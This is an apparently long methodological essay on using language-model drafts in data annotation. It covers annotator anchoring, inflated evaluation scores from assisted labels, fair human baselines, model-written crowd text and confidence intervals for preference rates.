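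The comparison between arguments for and against an answer doesn't have this problem, because all of those ratings come from the new study. People rated the same answer 0.6 to 1.1 points higher on a five-point scale after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. That is a large effect, given that the arguments were only a few sentences long and contained no new facts.

Showing annotators an argument for only one answer may narrow the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers. On Social IQa, the gap was 1.77 points without arguments. It would be 1.50 if only the correct answer came with a supporting argument, and 1.30 if only the wrong answer did. On CommonsenseQA, the gap would shrink from 1.94 to about 1.5 in both cases. So if the older ratings are a fair baseline, even an argument for the correct answer can make an easy choice less clear. However, these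 gaps combine ratings of single answers, and nobody in the experiment had to choose between two.

### Arguments about hateful posts

Explanations can sway annotators more easily when the label depends on interpretation. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators had labelled each post. All three had called 25 of the tweets hateful and another 25 normal, and they had disagreed on the other 50. GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, regardless of the reference label.

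The 2,400 respondents, who generally rated these explanations highly, scored each tweet's hatefulness from 1 to 5. Three people scored each tweet in each of eight conditions, one of which had no explanation. Tweets labelled non-hateful averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 after a short explanation of why they were hateful, and 2.73 after a short explanation of why they weren't. For tweets labelled hateful, the corresponding averages were 3.96, 3.94 and 3.57. Explaining why these tweets were hateful probably had little effect because people already agreed that they were.

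The researchers reported that explanations caused people to misjudge roughly 20 percent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged when the majority of three people who had read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who had not. But two groups of three will sometimes disagree even without explanations. If each person had an 80 percent chance of giving a tweet its usual label, two such groups would disagree on 19 percent of tweets. Half of the tweets in the study were chosen because people had disagreed about them before.

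Noise can't explain all the changed verdicts, since it would affect every type of explanation, and some types changed fewer verdicts than others. The average scores are better evidence of the harm explanations do than the 20 percent figure, which doesn't measure it. On average, the same non-hateful tweet seemed almost a full point more hateful after an argument for one side than after an argument for the other.

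### Suggested labels, speed and confidence

The largest of these experiments on annotation itself used suggested labels without explanations, so its results show the effect of a label alone and can't show whether an explanation would have made that effect stronger or weaker. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main set contained 200 New York quotes about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

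One group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggestions, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on screen. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with the Boston quotes and with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model.

The suggestions saved no time. Unassisted workers took an average of 54.3 seconds per New York quote, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66.2 and 78.8 seconds. The assisted workers also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed them down.

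Workers who had suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on test questions about it. Across all conditions, workers failed these questions 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers had picked questions on which people nearly always agree, so the test would detect workers who weren't reading but not subtle changes in how people understood a label.

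Suggestions had a much larger effect on the labels. Without help, the crowd chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With the suggestions in view, it chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose also rose, from 8 percent when they worked unaided to 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. This increase mostly reflects five people receiving the same hint, but a project manager who saw only the second figure might take it as a sign of reliable annotation.

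Some of the change may be improvement. With 20 labels to consider, people forget some, and a suggestion can remind them. Without expert labels, the study could not determine how many of the additions were correct. The models were also older, and the workers had no special knowledge of the communities. Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts might resist suggestions better.

Other projects have saved time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a model's yes-or-no answers on 24 emotions and related qualities for 40 short Polish texts. When they labelled independently, without the model's answers, they took about 50 percent longer, and agreement fell only slightly. This is weak evidence because there were only two annotators, and they had already practised the task with the model's answers. The result is still believable, since leaving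 24 answers as they are is quicker than entering them.

Experts can save time too. In Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, experts recording the details of events in news reports adopted 60 percent of a model's suggestions and spent 25 percent less time on that step. Suggestions seem most likely to save time when they replace typing or searching, and less likely to when the work is mainly reading a passage and deciding, because the annotator then has to read the suggestion as well.

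### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Projects often use their labels to evaluate a model. If annotators saw that model's suggestions while labelling, the evaluation is no longer independent of the model. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a standard score for tasks where a label applies to only some items.

F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

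F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose the reference contains a label 20 times, the model applies it 30 times, and 15 of these match. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.6. Now suppose the annotators see the model's suggestions and accept ten more of them. The reference then contains the label 30 times, 25 of which match the model's, and F1 rises to 0.83 although the model's output hasn't changed.

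GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels was 0.47 when scored against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For the label "trust, rapport and relationships", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

GPT-4's score against the unassisted labels is better to report than its score against the assisted ones, because only the unassisted workers hadn't seen the model's answers. It should come with a warning about noise, since those workers agreed with one another only to a low or moderate degree, and noisy reference labels lower even a good model's score. The assisted labels may be less noisy, but they contain the model's mistakes wherever people accepted them, so neither score is GPT-4's true accuracy.

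Other models may benefit as well. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model's score against the unassisted crowd's labels. If two models interpret the labels the same way, both will look better on a dataset that one of them helped to label.

Conclusions drawn from the labels can change too. Unassisted crowd workers found only four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, which made data the rarest personal motivation. Workers who had the list of suggestions found 19, which tied data for second place. A health department that read the second result might well decide to publish more statistics.

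The same problem can arise even when no one sets out to test a model on its own suggestions. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), a model labelled the moral values in posts about vaccination and the roles of those involved. Annotators saw the labels with the model's explanations and said whether the labels were right. All four participants who answered a survey found the task easier with explanations. The paper reports an accuracy of 90.79 percent, but this is the share of labels that a majority of annotators accepted after reading the explanations. A model that was right 70 percent of the time would score 85 percent on this measure if annotators accepted all its right labels and half its wrong ones.

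An inflated score also makes the break-even rule unreliable. In the invented project, drafts help when the model is right on more than 75 percent of items. A model that is right on 70 percent would lower the quality of the labels, but if its measured accuracy were inflated to 85 percent, it would seem to pass easily. The value of p therefore has to be measured against labels that people gave without help.

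### Safeguards

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have annotators choose a label before they see any help. To prevent anchoring, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on what a text reveals about its speaker, shows annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. An expert then reviews a set of items chosen mainly for disagreement.

This keeps the benefit of reminders, since the model suggested some labels that annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that something didn't look vegetarian. But an expert who reviews only disagreements won't catch mistakes that the annotator and the model share, so the review should also include a random sample of items on which they agree.

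In *ReasonScaffold* (Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), four annotators per task labelled 500 conversational utterances for sentiment or for whether they expressed an opinion. They then read a model's explanation for each utterance, without seeing the model's label, and could revise their own label if the explanation revealed something they had overlooked. They revised only 0.74 percent of sentiment labels and 1.05 percent of opinion labels, but agreement among annotators (kappa) rose from 0.76 to 0.98 on sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 on opinion.

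Kappa could rise this much from so few revisions only if nearly all the utterances had the same label. Revising 0.74 percent of labels can lower the disagreement between two annotators by at most 1.5 percentage points. Kappa has the same form as alpha, 1 − D_o / D_e, so for a drop that small to add 0.22, the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) can't have been much above 7 percent. A single label therefore covered about 96 percent of the utterances or more, and the rise in agreement came from roughly 15 labels out of 2,000.

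The researchers did not measure accuracy, and no group took a second look without explanations, so some of the revisions may have come from reading the item again. The low revision rate suggests that annotators did not anchor heavily on the model, though they may have anchored on their own first answers instead. It also limits the benefit, because if annotators change 1 percent of their labels, accuracy can't improve by more than one percentage point. Labelling first takes as long as unassisted work plus the time to read the explanation, so it makes sense when the goal is better labels rather than cheaper ones.

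Any project that shows help earlier needs an unassisted control group. The control group allowed Schroeder and colleagues to discover that GPT-4's score had risen by 0.32 and that one label had become almost five times as common. Their design is a good model for smaller projects. All groups labelled the same items, and each worker belonged to only one group, so nobody carried habits from assisted work into the control. The project can also use the control labels to estimate p and agreement between annotators. Rare labels need a large sample, because a label that applies to 2 percent of items will turn up only about four times in 200.

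A control group alone gives a poor estimate of l when the model is usually right. In the invented project, the model is right on 90 percent of items, so a trial with 1,000 items would include only 100 wrong drafts. If each of those 100 items received one assisted and one unassisted judgement, the estimated loss of 24 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The break-even point could then be anywhere from 60 to 82 percent. Planting another 300 wrong drafts would halve the margin.

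Wrong drafts are easy to produce, since GPT-4o wrote persuasive arguments for wrong answers when Palta and colleagues asked it to. The model's real mistakes on items with settled labels are better, because they are the mistakes annotators will meet in normal work. The answers to planted items should stay out of the dataset. Planted items should also be few enough that annotators don't learn to distrust every draft, since they would then resist wrong drafts better in the trial than in normal work. None of these experiments tested whether planting errors makes people more careful, so the reason to do it here is to measure how much harm wrong drafts do.

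Showing annotators arguments on both sides has had mixed results. When Wang, Hee and colleagues gave explanations for and against the label "hateful", average hatefulness scores stayed within 0.15 points of the scores without explanations. But individual verdicts can move in opposite directions without changing the average, and people who saw short explanations for both sides still changed their verdict on a significant number of tweets. Longer, step-by-step explanations for both sides did better.

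The longer pairs averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short pairs. Of the 300 people who saw the longer pairs, 69 didn't scroll down to read everything. Verdicts changed less often when the researchers excluded these 69, though people who read to the end are probably more careful anyway.

On the commonsense questions, showing both arguments together lowered the plausibility of correct answers by 0.75 points on Social IQa and 0.65 on CommonsenseQA, while wrong answers hardly changed. The difference between the two studies makes sense, because a disputed tweet often has a reasonable case on each side, whereas giving equal space to both sides of an easy question makes the answer look more doubtful than it is. Two-sided arguments are therefore best kept for items on which unassisted annotators have already disagreed. The arguments should fit on one screen and appear in random order so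 that the same side doesn't always come first.

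## Choosing the human explanations to compare against

When researchers report that a model explains labels better than people do, they have compared its explanations with one set of human ones, often written quickly and for little pay. A different set could reverse the result, so researchers need to choose the human explanations as carefully as they write the model's prompt.

### Two baselines for the same questions

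CoS-E and ECQA cover the same commonsense questions, but only ECQA's writers had to rule out the wrong options. Sun and colleagues checked whether the explanations in both sets give background and whether they leak the answer. An explanation gives background if it adds knowledge that helps a reader understand why the answer is right. It leaks the answer if a reader could use it to pick the right option without seeing the question.

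An explanation can provide relevant knowledge and also name the answer. One question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee, and CoS-E's explanation is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers.

One of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set (the part used to check models before the final test). The table gives the percentage in each category.

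| | Gives background | Gives no background |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 6.72 | 44.80 |
| Doesn't leak the answer | 4.83 | 43.65 |

In total, 88.45 percent of the explanations gave no background. For example, the explanation of why someone would like a large house is "This word is most relevant". As a check, three researchers independently sorted 100 of the explanations, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for background and 0.84 for leaking.

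Crowdworkers then compared the two datasets on 120 questions, seeing both explanations for each. They found background in 85.8 percent of ECQA's explanations and 30.0 percent of CoS-E's. The CoS-E figure was higher than the researcher's. They also judged that 83.3 percent of ECQA's explanations leaked the answer, compared with 43.3 percent of CoS-E's, so ECQA is a poor baseline for explanations meant as aids.

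Two further tests, on 100 questions, are small enough for any project to copy. To test whether explanations leaked the answer, Sun and colleagues hid the question and asked people to guess the answer from the explanation. Participants guessed correctly for 43 percent of CoS-E's explanations and 78 percent of ECQA's. To test whether explanations gave useful background, the researchers turned each question and its answer into a plain statement, such as that a human can find clothes that aren't pants at a dress shop. Participants imagined explaining the answer to someone who lacked the necessary knowledge, and chose the statement, the real explanation or neither. They chose neither for 92 of the 100 CoS-E items, but chose the real explanation for 73 of the ECQA items.

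Given these results, being preferred over CoS-E is weak evidence that an explanation is good, since the CoS-E text usually contained nothing that could explain the answer. Annotators' preference for GPT-3 was accordingly weaker when its explanations were compared with ECQA's.

Judgements of a human explanation can also depend on what appears beside it. When crowdworkers saw human explanations for the same 120 questions next to ones from T5, a small older model trained on each dataset, they found background in 45.8 percent of CoS-E's human explanations, up from 30.0 percent. For ECQA, the figure fell from 85.8 to about 63 percent. Different workers may account for some of this, but people also seem to grade an explanation against the one beside it. A project should therefore have some of its human explanations rated on their own before the comparison begins.

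### Whether specific means better

Better-educated writers don't guarantee a strong baseline. In Son and colleagues' study, explanations by graduate students averaged only 2.29 for specificity on a five-point scale, compared with 3.46 for the model's explanations and 3.63 for human explanations that the model had improved.

The human explanations varied widely in specificity, which the averages don't show. People wrote most of the vaguest explanations, and about 71 percent of theirs scored 1 or 2. But 8.9 percent of theirs scored 5, compared with 0.3 percent of the model's. If the best ones came from a few writers, a project could have built a much stronger baseline by hiring only them, but there is no published breakdown by writer.

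GPT-4o gave all these scores and had also revised the human texts. Son and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their main comparison of models because models tend to favour their own answers. The same bias could have inflated the specificity scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Even an accurate specificity score would not measure quality. In this dataset, one person explained an arrest over a backpack on a bench by saying that somebody hid drugs in it while the owner was in the restroom. That explanation is specific, but nothing in the image supports it, and a story about stolen jewellery would be just as specific. Each added detail is another claim that can be false. In an explanation of a label, a detail is useful only if it is true and bears on the choice between labels.

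Son and colleagues say that human explanations offer a broader range of perspectives, which a score for single texts can't detect. Their evidence for this is mixed. They measured how varied the word sequences were, which is different from how varied the ideas were. Human explanations were more varied for odd images with ordinary outcomes, while the model's were more varied for ordinary images with strange outcomes. But the model's explanations in the second group were nearly three times as long, which gives more room for variety.

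In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had people code the ideas in survey answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. The answers that a model had probably written mentioned a median of four themes each, compared with one for the others, but they were more similar to one another in meaning. A rater who reads one answer at a time would notice the number of themes but miss the similarity between answers. Researchers who want to know the range of reasons people have for a label should count the distinct reasons across the whole set of explanations.

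### Easy and hard items

The choice of items matters too. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022) compared people with GPT-3 on Winogrande, a collection of sentences with a blank and two options for filling it. In one, Katrina could afford a new car and Monica couldn't, because ___ had a well-paid job, and the task is to choose the right name.

The researchers measured difficulty by training a classifier on the dataset and recording how confident it was in each correct answer:

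confidence = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_E) / E

Here p_1 is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer after its first pass through the training data, p_2 after its second, and so on for E passes. The 500 items with the highest confidence counted as easy and the 500 with the lowest as hard. Another 100 came from around the middle.

Crowdworkers and GPT-3 both explained the answers as general rules about X and Y. The rules did not name the options, which prevented the most obvious leaks. Three raters compared the rules. The table shows the human lead, which is the percentage of comparisons that people won minus the percentage that GPT-3 won.

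| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | About level | About level |
| Support for the label | About level | 40 points |
| Generality | 20 points | 38 points |

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard items. If the human lead on support is zero for easy items and 40 points for hard ones, a test with 10 percent hard items will show a lead of 4 points, and a test with 50 percent will show a lead of 20. Both results would be correct for their own mix, so studies should report results separately by difficulty.

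Generality is nearly the opposite of specificity. The human rule for Katrina is that someone with a high-paying job can afford expensive purchases, while GPT-3's rule mentions a new car. GPT-3's rule would probably score higher for specificity, but Saha and colleagues wanted rules that would also explain other items. Which explanation is better depends on how the project will use it.

The experiment may exaggerate the human advantage on hard items. The researchers used a language model to define "hard", so the selection favoured items on which models are weak. GPT-3 might have compared better with people on items that people find hard. The researchers also discarded hard items when the writer disagreed with the label, which removes labelling errors but also items that the writer got wrong. Even after this filtering, only about two thirds of the human rules for hard items were acceptably general.

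Probably few of these sentences are difficult for current models, so a project should define difficulty using its own items, for example by how often annotators disagree when they label without help.

The writers had passed an eight-question test with no mistakes and had worked examples to follow. They earned 10 cents per explanation (raters earned 15 cents per task), at an hourly rate of 12 to 15 dollars, which implies only 24 to 30 seconds to read the sentence and write a rule. Human explanations therefore beat the machine-written ones on hard items with about half a minute spent on each, and the study can't show how much better people would have done with five minutes.

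### Expert writers

The best-known comparisons with an expert come from ethics. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosophy professor, answers readers' moral dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the test used 50 dilemmas and 900 raters, and the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

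Appiah sets a much higher standard than the usual human baseline. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, and GPT-4's were rated higher than the human ones. But the human writers were undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

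In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took more care over style, giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also chose 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. They point out that some of the columns in the GPT-4o comparison were published during the period covered by that model's training data, which may therefore have included some of Appiah's answers.

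When people rated one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than the human advice on a seven-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.48, so there was no clear difference. When people chose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The rate was 59.6 percent for members of the public, 51.3 percent for business students and 55.5 percent for a panel of clergy and ethics scholars. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent.

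These two comparisons don't show that models now explain labels as well as experts do. Moral dilemmas have no reference label, so nobody could check whether the advice led to the right answer. Both comparisons also used a single expert, who was writing a column for newspaper readers and didn't know it would be scored against a model's work, while GPT-4 had a sample of the expert's writing to copy. A fairer test for a legal or medical project would have several experts write new explanations for the same purpose as the model's.

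### Human text that a model wrote

People hired to write a human baseline may use a model to write it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, one dollar to summarise a medical abstract. They then trained a classifier to separate summaries written before ChatGPT existed from ones they had generated with it. Using this classifier, they estimated that workers had used a model to help write 33 to 46 percent of the 46 new summaries. As a check, they looked at the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, all of which the classifier had labelled as human.

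Newer estimates vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using a model. These criteria flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform for academic research, and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

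In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and six of the 44 had kept them in their data without any special treatment.

Contamination usually makes a comparison look closer than it is. Suppose that drafts win a share w of comparisons with text that people really wrote, and that a share c of the baseline secretly came from a model. If the secret texts are as good as the drafts, the drafts will win half of those comparisons, so that, leaving ties aside,

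observed share of wins = (1 − c) × w + c × 0.5

If w is 70 percent and a third of the baseline is contaminated, the drafts will appear to win 63 percent of comparisons. At the Mechanical Turk rate of 83.7 percent, they will appear to win 53 percent, and the project may report a tie. A real human advantage would shrink in the same way. The error can also go in other directions, because a worker's hasty prompt may produce worse text than the project's own drafts.

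Asking people not to use a model helps somewhat. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested this with 720 Prolific workers. Asking directly and showing the source text as an image cut the estimated share of model-written summaries from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. Combining the request with a block on copy and paste worked equally well.

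The request may have a drawback. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those from workers who received the request kept 6.2 percent fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. This is possibly because the other workers' summaries included some model-written ones that the classifier missed, and model-written summaries kept more keywords. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had a clearer drawback. Xu and Malkin found that 29.4 percent of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5 percent still seemed to have used a model.

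Detecting model-written text afterwards is unreliable. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed it, 28 used unusually fast work as a sign, but the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Judging by style is also risky because model-written answers tend to be more polished, so a project that discards answers for being too polished will also discard those of its best human writers and weaken the baseline. Keystroke records are better evidence, but they may miss software agents that fill in a form by themselves.

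Explanations written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly avoid this problem, but a current model's training data may include them. The safest baseline is therefore new explanations that people write under supervision.

### A specification for the baseline

A fair human baseline should meet five conditions, and the project should report how it met each one.

- People and the model get the same instructions, including the intended reader, the purpose, whether to rule out the other labels, and the same worked examples. If a pilot leads the project to improve the prompt, it should improve the writers' guidelines too and have them write again.
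- Both get the same information. Either both see the reference label or neither does, and if the model can search the web or consult reference documents, so can the writers.
- Both write to a stated length, because length alone can change ratings. The report should give the spread as well as the average. On Son and colleagues' odd images, human explanations averaged 32 tokens and the model's 25, but the standard deviations were 38.5 and 4.4.
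- The project knows who wrote each text, but the raters don't. Writers should be able to declare help from a model without losing pay. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend publishing the rules for excluding suspect text and comparing the results before and after exclusion. Hiding the source from raters matters because labels affect choices: in a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53.2 percent preferred the human advice when they could see who wrote it, and 46.3 percent when they couldn't.
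- The project records the pay and time for each explanation, along with the writers' qualifications and how many explanations each person wrote. It should also give some writers as long as they want on a sample that includes hard items. If the drafts beat the quick explanations but lose to the slow ones, the project has learned that its writers needed more time.

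## Comparing explanations side by side

The most common way to compare model-drafted explanations with human-written ones is to show people one of each for the same item and ask which is better. The result is a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which people choose a given source's explanation. Ties are reported separately.

### Setting up the comparison

Raters see the item, its reference label and two explanations, one written by a person and one by a language model. They don't know who wrote which, and the order is random so that neither source benefits from its position. They pick one explanation or declare a tie, and several people judge each item without seeing one another's votes.

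Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters which of two explanations better explained the answer and told them to ignore minor slips in grammar and spelling. Raters could also answer that the two were equally good or equally bad. Raters with only a slight preference were supposed to vote for that explanation and tick a box saying the choice was close. Each comparison took about 30 seconds and paid 12 cents, so three votes on each of 250 items came to $90.

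Reporting "equally good" and "equally bad" separately is better, although Wiegreffe and colleagues combine them in their published results. The distinction matters because a project can use the cheaper source when both explanations are good but has nothing to use when both are bad.

Some studies don't allow ties. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare passages from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. The scale had four points, from "strongly A" to "strongly B", so raters who saw no difference still had to pick a side. If such raters guess, their votes split about evenly and pull the preference rate towards 50 percent.

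Miletić and Falk also chose their 200 pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most. This makes sense for a pilot study of style, but it probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary edit. Items should be picked at random to find out how a project's drafts usually compare.

Comparisons also need to account for length. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.458 between an explanation's word count and people's ratings of it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. This doesn't prove that length itself sways people, since longer explanations may have been better because they contained more. But if one source writes much more than the other, a comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of better content.

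*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compares articles by professional fact-checkers with ones that three language models wrote about the same false claims. The human articles averaged 765 words and the models' only 335, even though the prompt asked for about 800. The researchers therefore used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs.

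Each of 99 readers judged five pairs of articles, in random order and without knowing that a model was involved. They preferred the model's article in about 62 percent of the 495 responses, whether the question was about clarity, completeness or persuasiveness. On completeness, they preferred the human article in 29.9 percent. The result is clear for short fact-checks, but most of the human articles were longer, and the short ones may not have been the fact-checkers' best work.

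Some readers may also have skimmed. Five pairs contained about 3,400 words, and the researchers accepted anyone who spent more than five minutes reading them. A reader could therefore pass at almost 700 words a minute, roughly three times the normal speed. The survey included attention checks, but a project with long explanations should set a longer minimum reading time.

### GPT-3 against crowd writers

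Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with the crowdworkers' explanations in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. They used 250 items per dataset and collected three votes on each, or 750 votes per comparison. In the first of three runs, GPT-3's prompt contained explanations from the dataset. In the second, it contained explanations that the researchers had written themselves. For the third, the researchers kept their own examples and used their trained filter to pick one of five drafts. The table gives the percentage of votes.

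| Dataset | How GPT-3's drafts were made | GPT-3 | Human | Tie | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd examples | 44.8 | 20.3 | 34.9 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' examples | 78.9 | 7.2 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' examples and filter | 93.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| ECQA | Crowd examples | 34.4 | 52.7 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples | 45.7 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples and filter | 70.1 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 0.05 |
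| e-SNLI | Crowd examples | 24.8 | 63.6 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples | 40.7 | 49.6 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples and filter | 43.2 | 49.9 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

The first two runs differed mainly in the text of the 115 example explanations. They used the same model, test items and human explanations, but the number of raters changed from 12 to 8 for e-SNLI and from 13 to 17 for ECQA. Because ECQA's explanations are long, prompts containing them held 8 or 16 examples, while prompts with the researchers' own explanations could hold 24.

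Different raters might explain part of the improvement, but a direct comparison of the two sets of drafts suggests the examples mattered. On CoS-E's questions, raters chose the drafts based on the researchers' examples in 79.6 percent of votes and the drafts based on crowd examples in 6.9 percent. With ECQA's explanations as the crowd examples, the figures were 74.7 and 15.9 percent. On e-SNLI, the gap was much smaller, at 42.4 to 30.8 percent. The remaining votes were ties.

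Beating an old prompt's drafts doesn't show how a new prompt's drafts would do against human-written explanations. For ECQA, the new drafts beat the old ones by almost 59 points, but GPT-3's share of the votes against the human writers rose by only 11 points.

CoS-E is a weak baseline, and GPT-3 was imitating its explanations in the first run. More than a third of the votes were ties, many of them probably between two bad explanations.

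On ECQA, the result depended heavily on how the model's explanations were drafted. The human explanations won by 18 points in the first run and lost by 50 in the last, although they and the model stayed the same. However, the filter was trained on crowdworkers' votes, and the comparison measures the same kind of appeal, so part of the gain may be a better match to crowdworkers' taste. On e-SNLI, the filter made little difference, possibly because it replaced only 36.4 percent of the drafts, compared with 62.4 percent on ECQA.

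How ties are counted can change which explanations appear better. Wiegreffe and colleagues write that, with their own examples, GPT-3's explanation was at least as good as the human one more than half the time on all three datasets. On e-SNLI, GPT-3 won 40.7 percent of votes and tied 9.7 percent, for a total of 50.4 percent. But by the same measure, the human explanation was at least as good as GPT-3's in 59.3 percent of votes. Excluding ties, GPT-3 won 45.1 percent of votes. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately lets readers calculate all of these figures.

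### The uncertainty in a preference rate

With the researchers' examples, GPT-3 lost to e-SNLI's writers by 8.9 points. To see whether chance could explain this, score each vote 1 if it went to GPT-3, −1 if it went to the human explanation and 0 if it was a tie. The average score is the gap

d = m − h

where m is GPT-3's share of the votes and h is the human share. For *n* independent votes, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to another, is

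standard error = √[(m + h − d²) / n]

Here m is 0.407 and h is 0.496, so the part in round brackets is 0.903 − 0.008, or 0.895. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. With 750 independent votes, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from −15.7 to −2.1, so people clearly won. With 250, the standard error is 6.0 points and the interval runs from −20.6 to +2.8, so the winner is uncertain.

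The 750 votes are worth between 250 and 750 independent votes, because the three raters for each item see the same two texts and agree to some extent. If GPT-3's explanation is plainly wrong, the first rater will probably vote against it and the others will too, so their votes add less information than votes on two new items would. The total would be worth only 250 votes if the three raters always agreed, and the full 750 if their votes were no more alike than votes on different items.

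A standard correction estimates where. If *k* people vote on each item and the correlation between votes on the same item is r, then

effective number of votes = total votes / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Krippendorff's alpha is a rough estimate of r. With an alpha of 0.2 and three raters, the 750 votes carry about as much information as 536 independent votes (750 / 1.4). The interval then runs from −16.9 to −0.9, so GPT-3 probably did lose, though perhaps by very little. If r were above about 0.36, the interval would include zero.

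The same calculation shows no clear winner on ECQA. GPT-3 led by 1.2 points with the researchers' examples, but with an alpha of 0.4, the 750 votes are equivalent to about 417 independent ones, and the interval for its lead runs from −7.9 to +10.3 points.

Raters are a separate source of uncertainty. Only eight crowdworkers cast all 750 votes on e-SNLI, an average of about 94 each, so one who always prefers the shorter text would affect dozens of votes. In Miletić and Falk's study, some raters clearly favoured the human passages for trustworthiness and authenticity, while others strongly preferred the improved ones.

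Suppose the gap between GPT-3 and the human writers varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 15 points. With eight raters, this variation adds a standard error of 15 / √8, or 5.3 points. Combined with the 4.1 points from the corrected vote count, the standard error becomes 6.7, and the interval runs from about −22 to +4. The 15 points are invented, but they show why the e-SNLI result may not hold for a different group of raters, even if it holds for new items.

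A program can calculate the interval directly from the votes, using a method called a bootstrap. It draws 250 items at random from the original 250, allowing repeats and keeping all the votes on each item together, and then recalculates the gap. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps is the interval. To allow for differences between raters as well, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the votes on each item, and the votes from each rater, lean toward one kind of explanation. Zhou and colleagues used such a model to study what influenced their readers' preferences.

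For a fixed number of votes, more items are better than more votes per item. Wiegreffe and colleagues' effective sample would have been 40 percent larger if they had spread their votes over 750 items with one vote each. A project still needs several votes on some items to measure agreement. With three votes per item and an r of 0.2, it would need about 410 items to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 8.9 points.

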